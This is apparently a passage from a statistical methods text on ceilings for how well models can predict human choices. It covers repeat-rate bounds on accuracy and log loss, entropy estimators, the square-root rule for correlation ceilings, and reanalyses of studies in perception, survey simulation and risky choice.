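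DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, directly compared a model's agreement with observers to the observers' agreement with themselves. The observers judged whether a boundary between two textures tilted left or right. The textures had the same average brightness and differed only in contrast. For each of five observers, DiMattina and Baker trained a small neural network on 3,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others that the observer had seen twice.

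The network produces a probability that the observer will answer "right". DiMattina and Baker tested a deterministic version, which always gives the more probable answer, and a stochastic version, which answers "right" with the network's probability. In their main design, the deterministic version's agreement with observers differed from the observers' self-agreement by a median of 2.2 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on how they fitted the network, and neither difference was statistically significant.

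Self-agreement is the lower end of the band for a model that always gives the more probable answer, although DiMattina and Baker describe it as an upper bound on model performance. If an observer agrees with herself 80% of the time, a perfect deterministic model could agree with her on up to 88.7% of trials. A model that only matches her self-agreement could therefore still improve by up to 8.7 points.

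The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the model matched self-agreement. The 2.2-point difference had a *p*-value of 0.063, the smallest that a two-sided paired rank test can give with five observers, so the result could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold however large the difference was.

The stochastic version has a different ceiling. Suppose an observer answers "right" to an image 80% of the time. A deterministic model that always predicts "right" for that image matches her answer 80% of the time. A stochastic model with exactly the correct probability matches it on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of trials, which is also her own repeat rate. In general, a model that has the correct probability for every choice and samples its answers from those probabilities will match a person's answers as often as she repeats them.

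The stochastic version of DiMattina and Baker's model fell short of this by a median of 7.5 or 8.8 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for every observer. If the model's probabilities were calibrated, observers would have answered "right" on, for example, 70% of the trials to which it gave a probability of 0.7. The shortfall would then equal twice the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, so a shortfall of 7.5 points would imply a typical error of about 0.19 in the predicted probability. Predicted probabilities that were too close to 0.5 could also cause a shortfall, and the fitting method, which penalises large weights, might have produced some. In either case, the stochastic comparison points to reducible error that the deterministic comparison does not reveal.

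The deterministic version predicted individual answers better but was worse at simulating the observers' overall performance. It overestimated the proportion of correct answers by about 6–8% because it leaves out the observers' internal noise.

### Normalised accuracy and simulated respondents

The same distinction matters for language models that simulate survey respondents. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) built a simulated counterpart for each of a large group of real participants. They scored each counterpart by normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy at predicting a person's answers divided by the person's agreement with her own earlier answers. The division adjusts for some people and some questions being harder to predict than others.

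A perfect model can have a normalised accuracy above 1 because the divisor is only the lower end of the band. In the running example, a perfect predictor scores 71.25/65.1, or 1.09. With two options, the largest possible score is 1.21, which requires a repeat rate of 58.6% and an equally strong preference on every problem. With many options, the limit can be higher, such as 1.41 at a repeat rate of 50%.

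The score also depends on how the simulated respondent chooses its answers. If it draws them at random from its predicted probabilities, a perfect simulation has an expected score of 1. If it always gives the most likely answer, the same model scores 1.09 in the running example, so scores from the two methods are not comparable. Always giving the most likely answer also means choosing A on every close problem, when the real person does so only 60% of the time. Random draws are better for researchers who want realistic variation, and the most likely answer is better for those who want the highest accuracy on individual questions.

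Normalised accuracy can also make a model look closer to the ceiling than it is. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and a model correctly predicts 68% of the answers. Its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. The ceiling is between 80% and 88.7%, so the model achieves between 77% and 85% of the best possible accuracy. These figures still overstate the model's performance, because random guessing would have a normalised accuracy of 0.625. If we subtract the 50% that guessing achieves from both the model's accuracy and the ceiling, the model achieves only 46–60% of the possible improvement over guessing.

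A low score may reflect missing information. A simulated respondent given only a participant's age, sex and region has a lower ceiling than one given information specific to her, and her repeat rate does not measure the difference.

Some studies of image recognition report both people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with models. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, the median kappa between a person's answers in two sessions was 0.85. The kappas between people and the models most like them were between 0.77 and 0.82. These models may have had more room to improve than the gap between those figures and 0.85 suggests, because a perfect predictor's kappa with a person can exceed that person's kappa with herself.

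One of those models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) similarly finds that the strongest models match people's pattern of errors better than the average pair of people match each other's. Noise can explain such results, because two people's answers both contain it, while a model that gives the same answer every time adds none. The results therefore don't necessarily show that a model is more typical of humans than a person is.

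### Putting an interval on the ceiling

The band assumes that the repeat rate is known exactly. In practice the rate has sampling error, which widens the range of plausible ceilings. Both ends of the band rise with *c*, so a simple way to allow for this error is to calculate an interval for *c*, take its lower limit as the lowest plausible ceiling, and put its upper limit into the formula for the band's upper end to get the highest.

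Suppose the person in the running example sees 1,000 problems twice and gives matching answers to 651. The standard error is √(0.651 × 0.349/1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for *c* runs from 62.1% to 68.1%. When *c* is 68.1%, the upper end of the band is 80.0%. The ceiling is plausibly between 62.1% and 80.0%, compared with 65.1% to 77.5% if we knew the repeat rate exactly. More repeated problems would narrow the range, but even an unlimited number would leave it 12.4 points wide.

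Sampling error matters most when the repeat rate is close to 50%, because the upper end rises steeply there. An increase in the repeat rate from 50% to 52% raises the upper end from 50% to 60%. If the observed rate falls below 50% by chance, the formula has no solution, and the analyst should set the upper end to 50% for that estimate and rely on the interval.

Bootstrapping is more flexible than the standard-error formula. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the repeated trials and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Klein and colleagues use this method for error consistency, a form of kappa that measures whether two respondents get the same items right and wrong. When the final score is an average of averages over people and conditions, they repeat the whole calculation on each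 new sample so the interval reflects every step.

Agreement measures can be imprecise. In their simulations with 400 trials, the 95% interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential image-recognition study that they reanalysed. They still found the general gap, but many reported differences between individual models were not statistically significant. Estimates of error consistency were also too low on average when there were few trials and respondents were almost always right or almost always wrong.

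The same method works for the ceiling. When the data come from several people, the analyst should resample people as well as the trials within each person. When comparing a model with the ceiling, the analyst should also include the model's predictions for the same trials in each new sample. The analyst can then calculate the model's accuracy, the repeat rate and both ends of the band from each sample, and put an interval on the differences between them. This is usually more precise than comparing separate intervals, because a sample of unusually easy problems tends to raise both the model's accuracy and the repeat rate.

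If the model's accuracy is reliably below the lower end, it has reducible error, provided that it receives the same information that was held fixed across the repeats and that memory or mood has not inflated the repeat rate. Accuracy reliably above the upper end should be impossible if the bound's assumptions hold, so it suggests that test answers leaked into the training data, that the person's preferences changed between presentations, or that the model has information that varied between the repeats.

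## From repeated choices to the best achievable likelihood

The repeat rate only narrows down the best achievable accuracy, but it determines the best achievable squared error exactly. On a problem where a person picks A with probability *p*, the irreducible squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that two of her answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The error is always half the chance of a mismatch, so this remains true after averaging over any mix of problems:

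$$\text{irreducible squared error} = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

In the running example, where *c* is 65.1%, this is 0.174. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, where 80.7% of answers matched, it is 0.0965. The analyst doesn't need to know how strongly the person's preferences vary from problem to problem.

Subtracting this figure from a model's squared error leaves the reducible error, the average of (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is the model's prediction. In the running example, a model with a squared error of 0.190 has a reducible error of 0.0156, so its predicted probabilities are typically off by about 0.125.

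Two answers to the same problem also give a direct estimate of the reducible error, which is the squared error a better model could remove. Let $p$ be the person's true probability of choosing A, $q$ the model's prediction of it, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the two answers, coded 1 for A and 0 for B. If the answers are independent, the expected value of $(y_1-q)(y_2-q)$ is $(p-q)^2$. For example, if the model predicts 0.7, the product is 0.09 when the person picks A twice, 0.49 when she picks B twice, and −0.21 when she picks each once. If her true probability is also 0.7, the expected value of the product is zero. A single product is a very noisy estimate, but the average over many repeated problems is informative.

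The estimate still needs a lot of data. With 1,000 repeated problems, the 95% interval for the irreducible error in the running example is about 0.174 ± 0.015. Always predicting one half gives a squared error of 0.25, so the largest possible improvement over that baseline is 0.076. The uncertainty of 0.015 is a fifth of this improvement.

### Bounds on the best log loss

Researchers usually fit choice models by maximising the likelihood, so they often want a ceiling for log loss as well. The log likelihood of a set of choices is minus the log loss per choice multiplied by the number of choices. The irreducible log loss in the running example is 0.516 nats per choice, so the best expected log likelihood for 1,000 choices is −516.

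For a single problem with two options, the repeat rate determines the entropy, because the larger choice probability must be (1 + √(2*c* − 1))/2. For an average over problems, it gives only a range. A power series shows why. Writing *s* for the strength of preference, |2*p* − 1|, the entropy of a choice is

$$H = \ln 2 - \frac{s^2}{2} - \frac{s^4}{12} - \frac{s^6}{30} - \dots$$

The overall repeat rate gives the average of *s*², which is 2*c* − 1, but not the averages of the higher powers.

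Those averages have limits, however. Since *s* is at most 1, none of the higher powers can exceed *s*². The coefficients 1/2, 1/12, 1/30 and so on add up to ln 2, so replacing every power with *s*² shows that the entropy is at least (1 − *s*²) ln 2. In the other direction, the average of *s*⁴ is at least the square of the average of *s*², and a similar inequality holds for each higher power. The average entropy is therefore highest when *s* is the same on every problem. Together these give

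$$2(\ln 2)(1-c) \;\le\; \bar{H} \;\le\; H\!\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}\right)$$

In the running example, the bounds are 0.483 and 0.533 nats, and the true value is 0.516. The lower bound is exact if the person is either certain or indifferent on each problem, and the upper bound is exact if their preferences are equally strong on every problem.

This band covers 7% of the distance between perfect prediction and a coin flip, compared with a quarter for the accuracy band at the same repeat rate. The log loss band is widest at a repeat rate of about 83%, where it spans 0.076 nats. The band for the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, from 0.268 to 0.343, is nearly that wide.

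The band looks wider relative to the possible improvement over a coin flip. A coin flip has a log loss of 0.693 nats, and the best model in the running example could improve on that by between 0.160 and 0.210 nats. The larger figure is about 30% above the smaller one, which matters when an analyst wants to know what share of the possible improvement a model has achieved.

Dividing the problems into groups also tightens the upper bound here. With the same two groups as before, it falls from 0.533 to 0.523. The lower bound stays at 0.483 because it is linear in *c*, so averaging over groups does not change it.

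Physicists use the same relation between repetition and entropy, and call the sum of squared probabilities (the repeat rate on a single problem) the index of coincidence. With more than two options, this sum no longer determines the entropy, even for one problem. *Entropic uncertainty relations for multiple measurements assigned with biased weights* (2023) gives the distribution with the least entropy for any value of the index. In that distribution, all the possible outcomes are equally likely except at most one, which is less likely. *Uncertainty relations in terms of generalized entropies derived from information diagrams* (2023) describes a simpler lower bound, made of straight lines between the points at which one, two, three or more outcomes are equally likely. For a repeat rate *c* of 50% or more, this bound is 2(ln 2)(1 − *c*), however many options there are. People who repeat 65.1%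 of their answers to five-option questions therefore also have an irreducible log loss of at least 0.483 nats.

### What more presentations add

A third presentation of each problem makes the estimate of *c* more precise, but estimating the next term in the series requires a fourth. A person who sees a problem four times chooses A twice and B twice with probability 6*p*²(1 − *p*)². The share of problems with an even split, divided by 6, therefore estimates the average of *p*²(1 − *p*)², which can be combined with *c* to estimate the average of *s*⁴.

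In the running example, 22.2% of problems would split evenly over four presentations, so the average of *s*⁴ is 0.197. Together, the averages of *s*² and *s*⁴ limit the average entropy to between 0.506 and 0.519 nats. Going from two presentations to four narrows this band from 0.050 to 0.013 nats, if there are enough problems to estimate both averages precisely.

No finite number of presentations removes the uncertainty completely, because with *m* presentations the expected value of any statistic is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *m*, and the entropy is not a polynomial. For the same reason, no estimator of the entropy is unbiased for every *p*. *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* (Grassberger, 2008) states this as a general result for finite samples. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (Grassberger, 2021) constructs an unbiased estimator, but choosing its settings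 requires knowing the true probabilities, which already determine the entropy.

### Estimating the entropy of each problem

A more obvious approach is to estimate the entropy of each problem separately and average the results. The simplest version, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed share of A choices as the choice probability. This estimate is much too low when each problem is presented only a few times.

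With two presentations, the observed share is 0, one half or 1. The plug-in entropy is zero when the answers match and ln 2 when they differ, so its expected value is (1 − *c*) ln 2, exactly half the lower bound in the previous section. In the running example this is 0.242 nats, less than half of the true 0.516. With three presentations, the plug-in entropy is zero for unanimous answers and 0.637 for a two-to-one split, and its expected value in the example is 0.333.

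The estimate is low because it scores the shares against the answers that produced them. When someone picks A on both occasions, the plug-in method assigns B zero probability and estimates zero uncertainty, even if she would pick B a fifth of the time. An analyst who used the plug-in estimate as the irreducible error would therefore set the ceiling on likelihood too high. In the running example with two presentations, a model with every probability right would appear to have 0.274 nats of reducible error.

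Adding more problems does not fix this, because the error has the same sign almost everywhere and does not average out. With two presentations each, a million problems would still give a biased estimate of 0.242, but a very precise one. Paninski (2003) warns that estimates can remain biased after a standard correction and that the usual confidence intervals can greatly understate the error.

The Miller–Madow correction adds back the expected shortfall. The curvature of the entropy at *p* is −1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the variance of the observed share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Half their product is −1/(2*m*), which doesn't depend on *p*, so the correction adds 1/(2*m*) for every problem with two options. It is accurate when *m* is large, but with two presentations it adds 0.25 nats even to problems on which the person always chooses the same option. The corrected estimate then averages 0.316 nats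 on the clear problems, where the true entropy is 0.199, and 0.597 nats on the even problems, where it is 0.693.

The jackknife estimates the shortfall from the data. The analyst leaves out each answer in turn, recalculates the plug-in entropy from the rest, and uses the change to extrapolate to an unlimited number of presentations:

$$\hat{H}_{J} = m\,\hat{H}_{\text{plug-in}} - (m-1)\,\bar{H}_{\text{leave-one-out}}$$

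With two presentations, leaving one out always gives an entropy of zero, so the jackknife doubles the plug-in estimate. Its expected value is 2(ln 2)(1 − *c*), the same as the lower bound from the repeat rate. With three presentations, it comes very close to the true average in the running example, but partly by luck, since it is too low on the clear problems and too high on the even ones. On the even problems, its expected value is 0.739 nats, which is above the maximum entropy for a choice between two options.

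Grassberger corrects the logarithms instead. His simpler estimator replaces the logarithm of each count with the digamma function ψ, which for whole numbers starts at ψ(1) = −0.577 and increases by 1/*n* from ψ(*n*) to ψ(*n* + 1). If the person picks A on *k* of *m* presentations, the estimate is

$$\hat{H}_{\psi} = \psi(m) - \frac{k}{m}\psi(k) - \frac{m-k}{m}\psi(m-k)$$

with the term for an option she never picks left out. For two presentations it gives 1 nat when the answers differ and 0 when they match. Its expected value is the sum of the first *m* − 1 terms of a series for the entropy:

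$$\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{p(1-p)^j+(1-p)p^j}{j}$$

The missing terms are all positive, so the estimate is always too low on average. They shrink quickly when the two options are about equally likely and slowly when one is rare.

Grassberger's preferred estimator also adds a small term to each digamma value, with a sign that depends on whether the count is odd or even. *Entropy estimates of small data sets* (2008) describes this version as the state of the art, but Grassberger derived it for many outcomes that are each rare, which is very different from a choice between two options. The first term in the original formula is ln *m* rather than ψ(*m*). With two options, this gives an average of 0.661 nats for two presentations in the running example, and for three it gives 0.718, which is worse than a coin flip. The version in *Entropy estimates of small data sets* uses ψ(*m*) and does much better.

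A leave-one-out predictor predicts each answer from the person's other answers to the same problem, which avoids the plug-in method's mistake of scoring answers it has already used. It needs smoothing, because otherwise the log loss would be infinite whenever the other answers were unanimous and the held-out answer differed. A common choice is to add one imaginary A and one imaginary B, so a person who picked A on the only other presentation has a predicted probability of two thirds of picking A.

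This predictor errs in the opposite direction, making the ceiling look too easy to reach. Its expected log loss is the entropy plus the divergence between its rough probabilities and the true ones, so it is never below the irreducible loss.

The expected values below are calculations for the running example, where the true average is 0.516 nats.

| Estimate of the irreducible log loss | Two presentations | Three | Ten |
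|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.242 | 0.333 | 0.462 |
| Miller–Madow | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Jackknife | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Grassberger, digamma only | 0.349 | 0.436 | 0.507 |
| Grassberger, preferred version with ψ(*m*) | 0.391 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Leave-one-out predictor | 0.647 | 0.621 | 0.558 |

The plug-in estimate and the leave-one-out predictor are on opposite sides of the true value whatever the choice probabilities, so an analyst can report both as a bracket. But even with ten presentations, the bracket runs from 0.462 to 0.558, about twice as wide as the band that the repeat rate gives with only two. The repeat rate does better because the analyst averages over problems before applying the nonlinear step, so the noise in each problem's share mostly cancels before it can cause a bias.

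With two or three presentations of each problem, the bounds from *c* are therefore safer. With ten or more, the corrected estimates are useful, particularly if several of them agree. The jackknife and Miller–Madow estimates look as accurate as they do in the table because their errors cancel across this mix of problems. They would look less accurate on a set made up mostly of clear problems.

### Absolute fit in a study of perception

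In *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies in multisensory heading perception*, Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018) used an entropy estimate to judge the absolute fit of their models. Eleven observers each sat on a moving platform and watched a field of stars that simulated movement. The simulated direction and the platform's direction were either the same or up to 40 degrees apart. In the explicit task, the observers judged whether the two directions were the same. In the implicit task, they judged whether the platform was moving left or right of straight ahead.

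Acerbi and colleagues compared several accounts of how people combine the two signals. A Bayesian observer weighs the probability that both signals have one cause. A fixed-criterion observer treats them as having one cause whenever they seem close enough together, regardless of how reliable the signals are. A forced-fusion observer always combines them in the implicit task.

To score each model, the researchers extended a method from earlier work on visual search. They estimated the model's log loss ℓ on left-out trials and the entropy *h* of the answers, using Grassberger's estimator for the entropy. Their goodness of fit, expressed per choice, is

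$$g = \frac{\ln 2 - \ell}{\ln 2 - h}$$

A model that does no better than a coin flip scores 0%, and one whose log loss equals the estimated entropy scores 100%.

| Data and model | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|
| Explicit task, best models | 76% |
| Explicit task, same answer probability on every trial | 14% |
| Implicit task, best models | 97% |
| Implicit task, same answer probability on every trial | 0.3% |
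| All tasks fitted together, best models | 91% |

The 76% suggests that even the best models of the explicit task missed something systematic. Acerbi and colleagues also saw consistent discrepancies between their Bayesian models' predictions and the answers, which they suggest may be partly due to the assumptions about sensory noise.

In the implicit task, the best Bayesian, fixed-criterion and forced-fusion models all scored about 97%, and the data were not enough to determine which account was right. Acerbi and colleagues found evidence against forced fusion only when they fitted all the tasks together.

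These percentages also depend on the entropy estimate. There were 297 combinations of direction, disagreement and reliability. Each observer completed 700 to 1,200 explicit trials, or about two to four per combination, and 2,100 to 3,000 implicit trials, or about seven to ten per combination. If entropy were calculated separately for each combination, its bias would depend on the exact form of the estimator. At eight trials, Grassberger's preferred version with ln *m* overstates the entropy of most two-option choices by roughly 0.06 nats. If the best possible improvement over a coin flip were 0.30 nats, this error would make a true score of 78% appear to be 97%.

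The reported standard errors, such as three percentage points for the 76%, would not reveal such a problem. They reflect how much the scores differ between observers, and a bias in the estimator would affect every observer similarly.

### Placing a model between chance and the ceiling

The score used by Acerbi and colleagues works for any held-out log likelihood. Suppose a model has a log loss of 0.55 nats on the running example. It improves on a coin flip by 0.143 nats, and the largest possible improvement is 0.177, so it scores 81%. An analyst who knows only the repeat rate would use the two bounds on the entropy and report a range from 68% to 89%.

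The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of ceiling. The person in the running example picks A on 71% of trials. A model that ignores the problem and always gives A this probability has a log loss of 0.600, which scores 53% against the coin-flip baseline. If this model is the baseline instead, the model with a log loss of 0.55 achieves 60% of the possible improvement. The coin flip is a reasonable baseline when the labels A and B are arbitrary and balanced, as left and right nearly were in the implicit task. Otherwise, a model can score above zero just by matching how often each answer is chosen.

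Both the model's score and the ceiling have sampling error. With 1,000 problems shown twice, the interval for the repeat rate in the running example is 62.1% to 68.1%. The lower entropy bound at 68.1% and the upper bound at 62.1% put the irreducible log loss between 0.442 and 0.567 nats. The model's 81% could then be anywhere from 57% to 113%. This range leaves out the error in the model's own log loss, which has a standard error of about 0.01 nats over 2,000 choices. A dataset of this size is therefore too small to show whether such a model has reached the ceiling or could still improve substantially.

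Bootstrapping the model's loss and the ceiling together, as for accuracy, gives a fairer interval than combining the two extremes. The analyst should report the difference in nats as well as the percentage, because when people are close to indifferent on most problems, the percentage's denominator is close to zero and small errors in it produce large errors in the score. The bootstrap does not correct bias in the entropy estimate, so it is best to repeat it for both entropy bounds or for two estimators that err in opposite directions.

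### Scores above the ceiling

No model can have an expected log loss below the true entropy of the choices given its inputs, but a model can easily beat an estimated ceiling on a particular test set. The entropy is an average over the answers a person might have given. If the person gives their usual answers slightly more often than expected, every good model's loss falls. A model with exactly the right probabilities would beat the true ceiling on roughly half of all large test sets. Choosing the best of many models on the same test set makes beating the ceiling even more likely.

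A ceiling estimate that is too easy to reach has a similar effect, and more data will not remove it. The leave-one-out predictor has a log loss of 0.647 with two presentations and 0.621 with three. The model that always predicts A with probability 0.71 beats both, although it uses no information about the problems. Beating a leave-one-out predictor built from a few answers is therefore not evidence that a model is near the ceiling.

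Extra information can lower the best log loss a model can achieve without changing the ceiling that the analyst measured. Suppose, as before, that the person's probability of choosing A on a close problem is 0.8 on half of days and 0.4 on the rest, and that the analyst measured the repeats on unrelated days. A model given only the problem can achieve a log loss of at best 0.673 nats on close problems. A model that can also tell which kind of day it is, perhaps from the person's other answers, can achieve 0.587. Averaged over all four kinds of problem, the best log loss falls from 0.516 to 0.495, and a perfect model with this information would score 112%.

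Testing the model on a fresh set of repeated problems can distinguish these explanations. An advantage due to luck should disappear, while one due to extra information should persist until the analyst removes the input that carries it. If the advantage persists even when the model receives only the problem and the person's identity, the entropy estimate is most likely wrong.

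## Ceilings when the target is the share of people choosing an option

In many studies, researchers give each problem to a group and predict the share of people who choose each option, rather than each person's choice. Averaging over people removes much of the noise. If 100 people each choose A with probability 0.6, a model given only the problem can correctly predict at most 60% of their individual answers on average. But the share who choose A will typically differ from 60% by only about five percentage points.

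Researchers usually score these predictions by their Pearson correlation with the observed shares across problems. The correlation is 1 if plotting predicted against observed shares gives a perfectly straight, rising line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. It ignores any constant error, so a model whose predictions are all 20 percentage points too high can still score 1. It also depends on the choice of problems, because the same amount of noise lowers the correlation less when the true shares vary widely.

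### The square-root rule

Let *y* be the observed share on a problem and *s* the share expected in an endless supply of similar people. The difference, *y* − *s*, is noise. A model's prediction *f* depends only on the problem, so it is unrelated to the noise, and its covariance with *y* is the same as its covariance with *s*. Its correlation with the observed shares is therefore

$$\text{Corr}(f,y) = \text{Corr}(f,s)\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(y)}}$$

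The first factor is at most 1, and a model that predicts *s* exactly reaches that limit, so the square root is the ceiling.

The true shares are unknown, but two independent measurements of the same problems give an estimate of the ratio under the root. Their noise is unrelated, so they covary only through *s*, and their correlation, called the reliability ρ, is Var(*s*)/Var(*y*). The best possible correlation with one noisy measurement is therefore √ρ, which *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* derives at greater length.

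The ceiling is higher than the reliability because a second measurement adds its own noise to the comparison and a perfect model does not. If two measurements correlate at 0.64, a perfect model correlates with either of them at 0.80.

Reliability is the ceiling on a different score, the proportion of variance explained. A reliability of 0.64 means that a perfect model explains 64% of the variance in the observed shares. The two ceilings are easy to confuse because researchers calculate reliability as a correlation. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) warns neuroscientists against confusing them.

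### How the ceiling rises with more people

Adding people leaves the variance of the true shares unchanged and divides the noise variance by the increase in sample size. If ρ is the reliability of the original sample, a sample *k* times as large has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a mental test would become with more questions.

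Suppose everyone in a population has the same choice probabilities as the person in the running example. The reliability of one person's answers is then 0.149, which is also that person's kappa when A is always the risky option. The formula gives the rest of this table.

| People answering each problem | Reliability | Best possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
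| 20 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The figures would be the same if people's probabilities differed but averaged out to these values, because a randomly chosen person's single answer would vary just as much.

An analyst can estimate this kind of ceiling even if nobody answers the same problem twice. The analyst can split the people at random into two halves, correlate the halves' shares across problems, and use the formula with *k* = 2 to find the reliability of the whole group's shares. Averaging over many random splits makes the result less dependent on any one split.

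### Do models agree with people more than people agree with themselves?

Sifar and Srivastava had participants answer the same problems at least a week apart, and used the retest correlations to question some of the best-known models of risky choice. In their first report, the shares of participants choosing the risky option correlated at 0.78 between the first and second weeks, and at 0.67 between the first and third. They proposed the retest correlation as an upper bound for realistic models of described gambles.

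Published models had done better. The gambles came from a 2010 tournament at the Technion, in which teams fitted models to one set of problems and predicted the choices on another. The baseline model, cumulative prospect theory, assumes that people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Its correlations on the two sets were 0.85 and 0.86. The winning model, a logistic regression, scored 0.92 and 0.94. A later model, BEAST, which combines expected value with four simulated biases, reached 0.95 on other data.

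Much of the gap arose because each share was based on a small number of people. About 58 people took part, but each retest comparison used only 14 or 15 of them per problem. When Sifar and Srivastava pooled the two comparisons in *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, apparently for the same participants, the retest correlation rose to 0.85. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts nearly the same increase, from 0.725 (the average of the two earlier correlations) to 0.84, because doubling the number of people makes the shares less noisy even if no one chooses more consistently.

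The retest correlation of 0.85 compares two noisy sets of shares, so a perfect model should agree with people's shares better than a retest does. The square-root rule puts the ceiling at 0.92. With 60 problems, the 95% interval is about 0.76 to 0.91 for the retest correlation and 0.87 to 0.95 for the ceiling. No published correlation is above the top of the ceiling's interval.

The ceiling also applies only to the dataset it was calculated from. In later tournaments, participants answered each problem several times in one sitting, so those shares average over more choices and could be more reliable. BEAST's 0.95 should therefore be compared with a ceiling calculated from its own data.

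The same correction applies to the proportion of variance explained. Sifar and Srivastava square their retest correlation, conclude that people's later choices predict about 70% of the variability in their earlier ones, and suggest this as a benchmark for models. But a noise-free model could explain 85% of the variance, because the retest correlation is already a proportion of variance and does not need squaring.

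### The case for overfitting

Sifar and Srivastava make a more careful claim in their second report than in their first. They accept that a model's correlation can technically exceed the retest figure, but argue that this is not evidence of a better model, because the correlation would probably fall if the same people answered again on another day.

If two sessions correlate at 0.85 and a model correlates at 0.98 with one of them, its correlation with the other can be at most 0.94. This limit is mathematical, so it holds for any predictions, even those made by someone who has seen the answers. It is therefore loose. It allows a correlation of 0.96 with both sessions, which the average of their standardised shares would achieve. A model that has not seen the answers has an expected ceiling of 0.92, and a perfect model would be expected to do at least that well on a second day.

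The evidence from fitted models is harder to dismiss. The winning model's correlation was 0.93 when Sifar and Srivastava fitted and tested it on everyone's first answers. When they fitted it to one session and tested it on the other, the correlation fell to 0.84 or 0.87 and the squared error rose from 0.004 to 0.011. The model's correlation with their participants' first answers was 0.83 when it was fitted to the tournament's choices instead.

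However, the shares in these tests had different amounts of noise. All 58 participants contributed to the first-answer shares, but only about 29 people per problem contributed to each side of the retest. We can estimate the variance of the noise in a share *y* from *n* people as *y*(1 − *y*)/(*n* − 1). Subtracting the average of these estimates from the variance of the observed shares gives the variance of the true shares, which we can use to calculate a ceiling for each test. We calculated the ceilings below from the shares that Sifar and Srivastava list for each problem.

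| Shares the winning model predicted | Choices used to fit it | Correlation | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's first answers | The same answers | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| First answers to repeated problems | Second answers to those problems | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Second answers to repeated problems | First answers to those problems | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Everyone's first answers | The tournament's choices | 0.83 | 0.94 |

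We would expect the smaller samples to cause more than half of the drop between sessions. The rest could come from overfitting or real changes between sessions.

The ceiling is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the drop from 0.93 to 0.83. The tournament's own shares correlate at only 0.81 with those of Sifar and Srivastava's participants. The tournament's shares are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests that about 20 people answered each problem. If so, their reliability is about 0.86, and a perfect model of the tournament's population would correlate with the new shares at about 0.87. A model fitted without information about the new participants could not be expected to do much better. The winning model's 0.83 is above the 0.81 from the raw shares and somewhat below the 0.87.

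The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.93 for the tournament's original problems, close to the winning model's score of 0.92. The model's score of 0.94 came from a second set of problems, which the teams had not used for fitting. Overfitting to the first set should have lowered the score on the second, although choosing the winner by its score on the second set biases that score somewhat upward.

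Sifar and Srivastava also fitted 16 models, published over three centuries, to the tournament's choices and tested them on their own data. The oldest model, expected value, came close to the retest figure, and later models hardly improved on it. Sifar and Srivastava conclude that simple models explain nearly all of the predictable variation in shares. The limit on transfer could also explain why later models improved so little, since no model fitted to the tournament's population could be expected to score much above 0.87.

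The room for improvement is clearer in squared error. The noise variance in the retest shares averages about 0.0076, and the winning model's error between sessions was 0.011, so a better model could remove roughly 0.0034. This means that, after subtracting the noise, the winning model's predictions were typically wrong by about 6 percentage points. The same calculation for prospect theory, with errors of 0.017 and 0.018, gives a typical miss of about 10 points. All of these estimates are rough, since 60 problems leave a correlation uncertain by several hundredths.

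The same caution applies to their comparison with gambles learned from experience. For those problems the retest correlation was 0.89, and a simple model that draws a few outcomes from each option and picks the option with the higher average scored 0.84 and 0.86 between sessions. Sifar and Srivastava suggest that this model may be close to optimal. It does transfer better than the models of described gambles, but the square-root rule puts the ceiling at 0.94, so the model has more room to improve than it would if the ceiling were 0.89.

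Sifar and Srivastava's warning about choosing between models still applies. When several models score between 0.92 and 0.95 on a few dozen problems, the ranking may easily change in a new sample. They also point out that tournaments can reward models tuned to a reused test set. A model that predicts shares almost perfectly may still predict individuals poorly. Kappa between sessions was only 0.10 or 0.14 for the winning model against each participant's choices, compared with 0.32 for participants' own answers.

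### Retesting the same people or recruiting new ones

An observed share can differ from the population's share because the sample may contain unusually many people who like that gamble, and because each person may answer differently from one occasion to the next. Retesting the same people changes only the second source of error, while recruiting new people changes both. In a retest, people's lasting tastes appear in both sessions, so the error that comes from who was sampled is counted as signal in the retest correlation.

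In Sifar and Srivastava's retest data, the noise variance (0.0076) is a fifth of the total variance in the shares (0.038). The shares from two separate groups of 29 people from the same population would therefore correlate at about 0.80, compared with 0.85 when the same people are retested. By this estimate, about three quarters of the noise comes from people changing their answers and a quarter from which people were sampled.

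The ceiling is then 0.89 for a model given only the problem, and 0.92 for a predictor also given the lasting preferences of the people who answered it. The same people's shares from the previous week contain some of that information, but a model fitted to other problems or other people does not have it.

This difference arises partly because Sifar and Srivastava repeated a different random set of problems for each person, so every problem had its own group of respondents. If the same people answer every problem, an unusually cautious group lowers the share choosing the risky option on all of them. To the extent that it lowers those shares equally, the correlation doesn't change, though the group's tastes for particular kinds of gamble still affect it.

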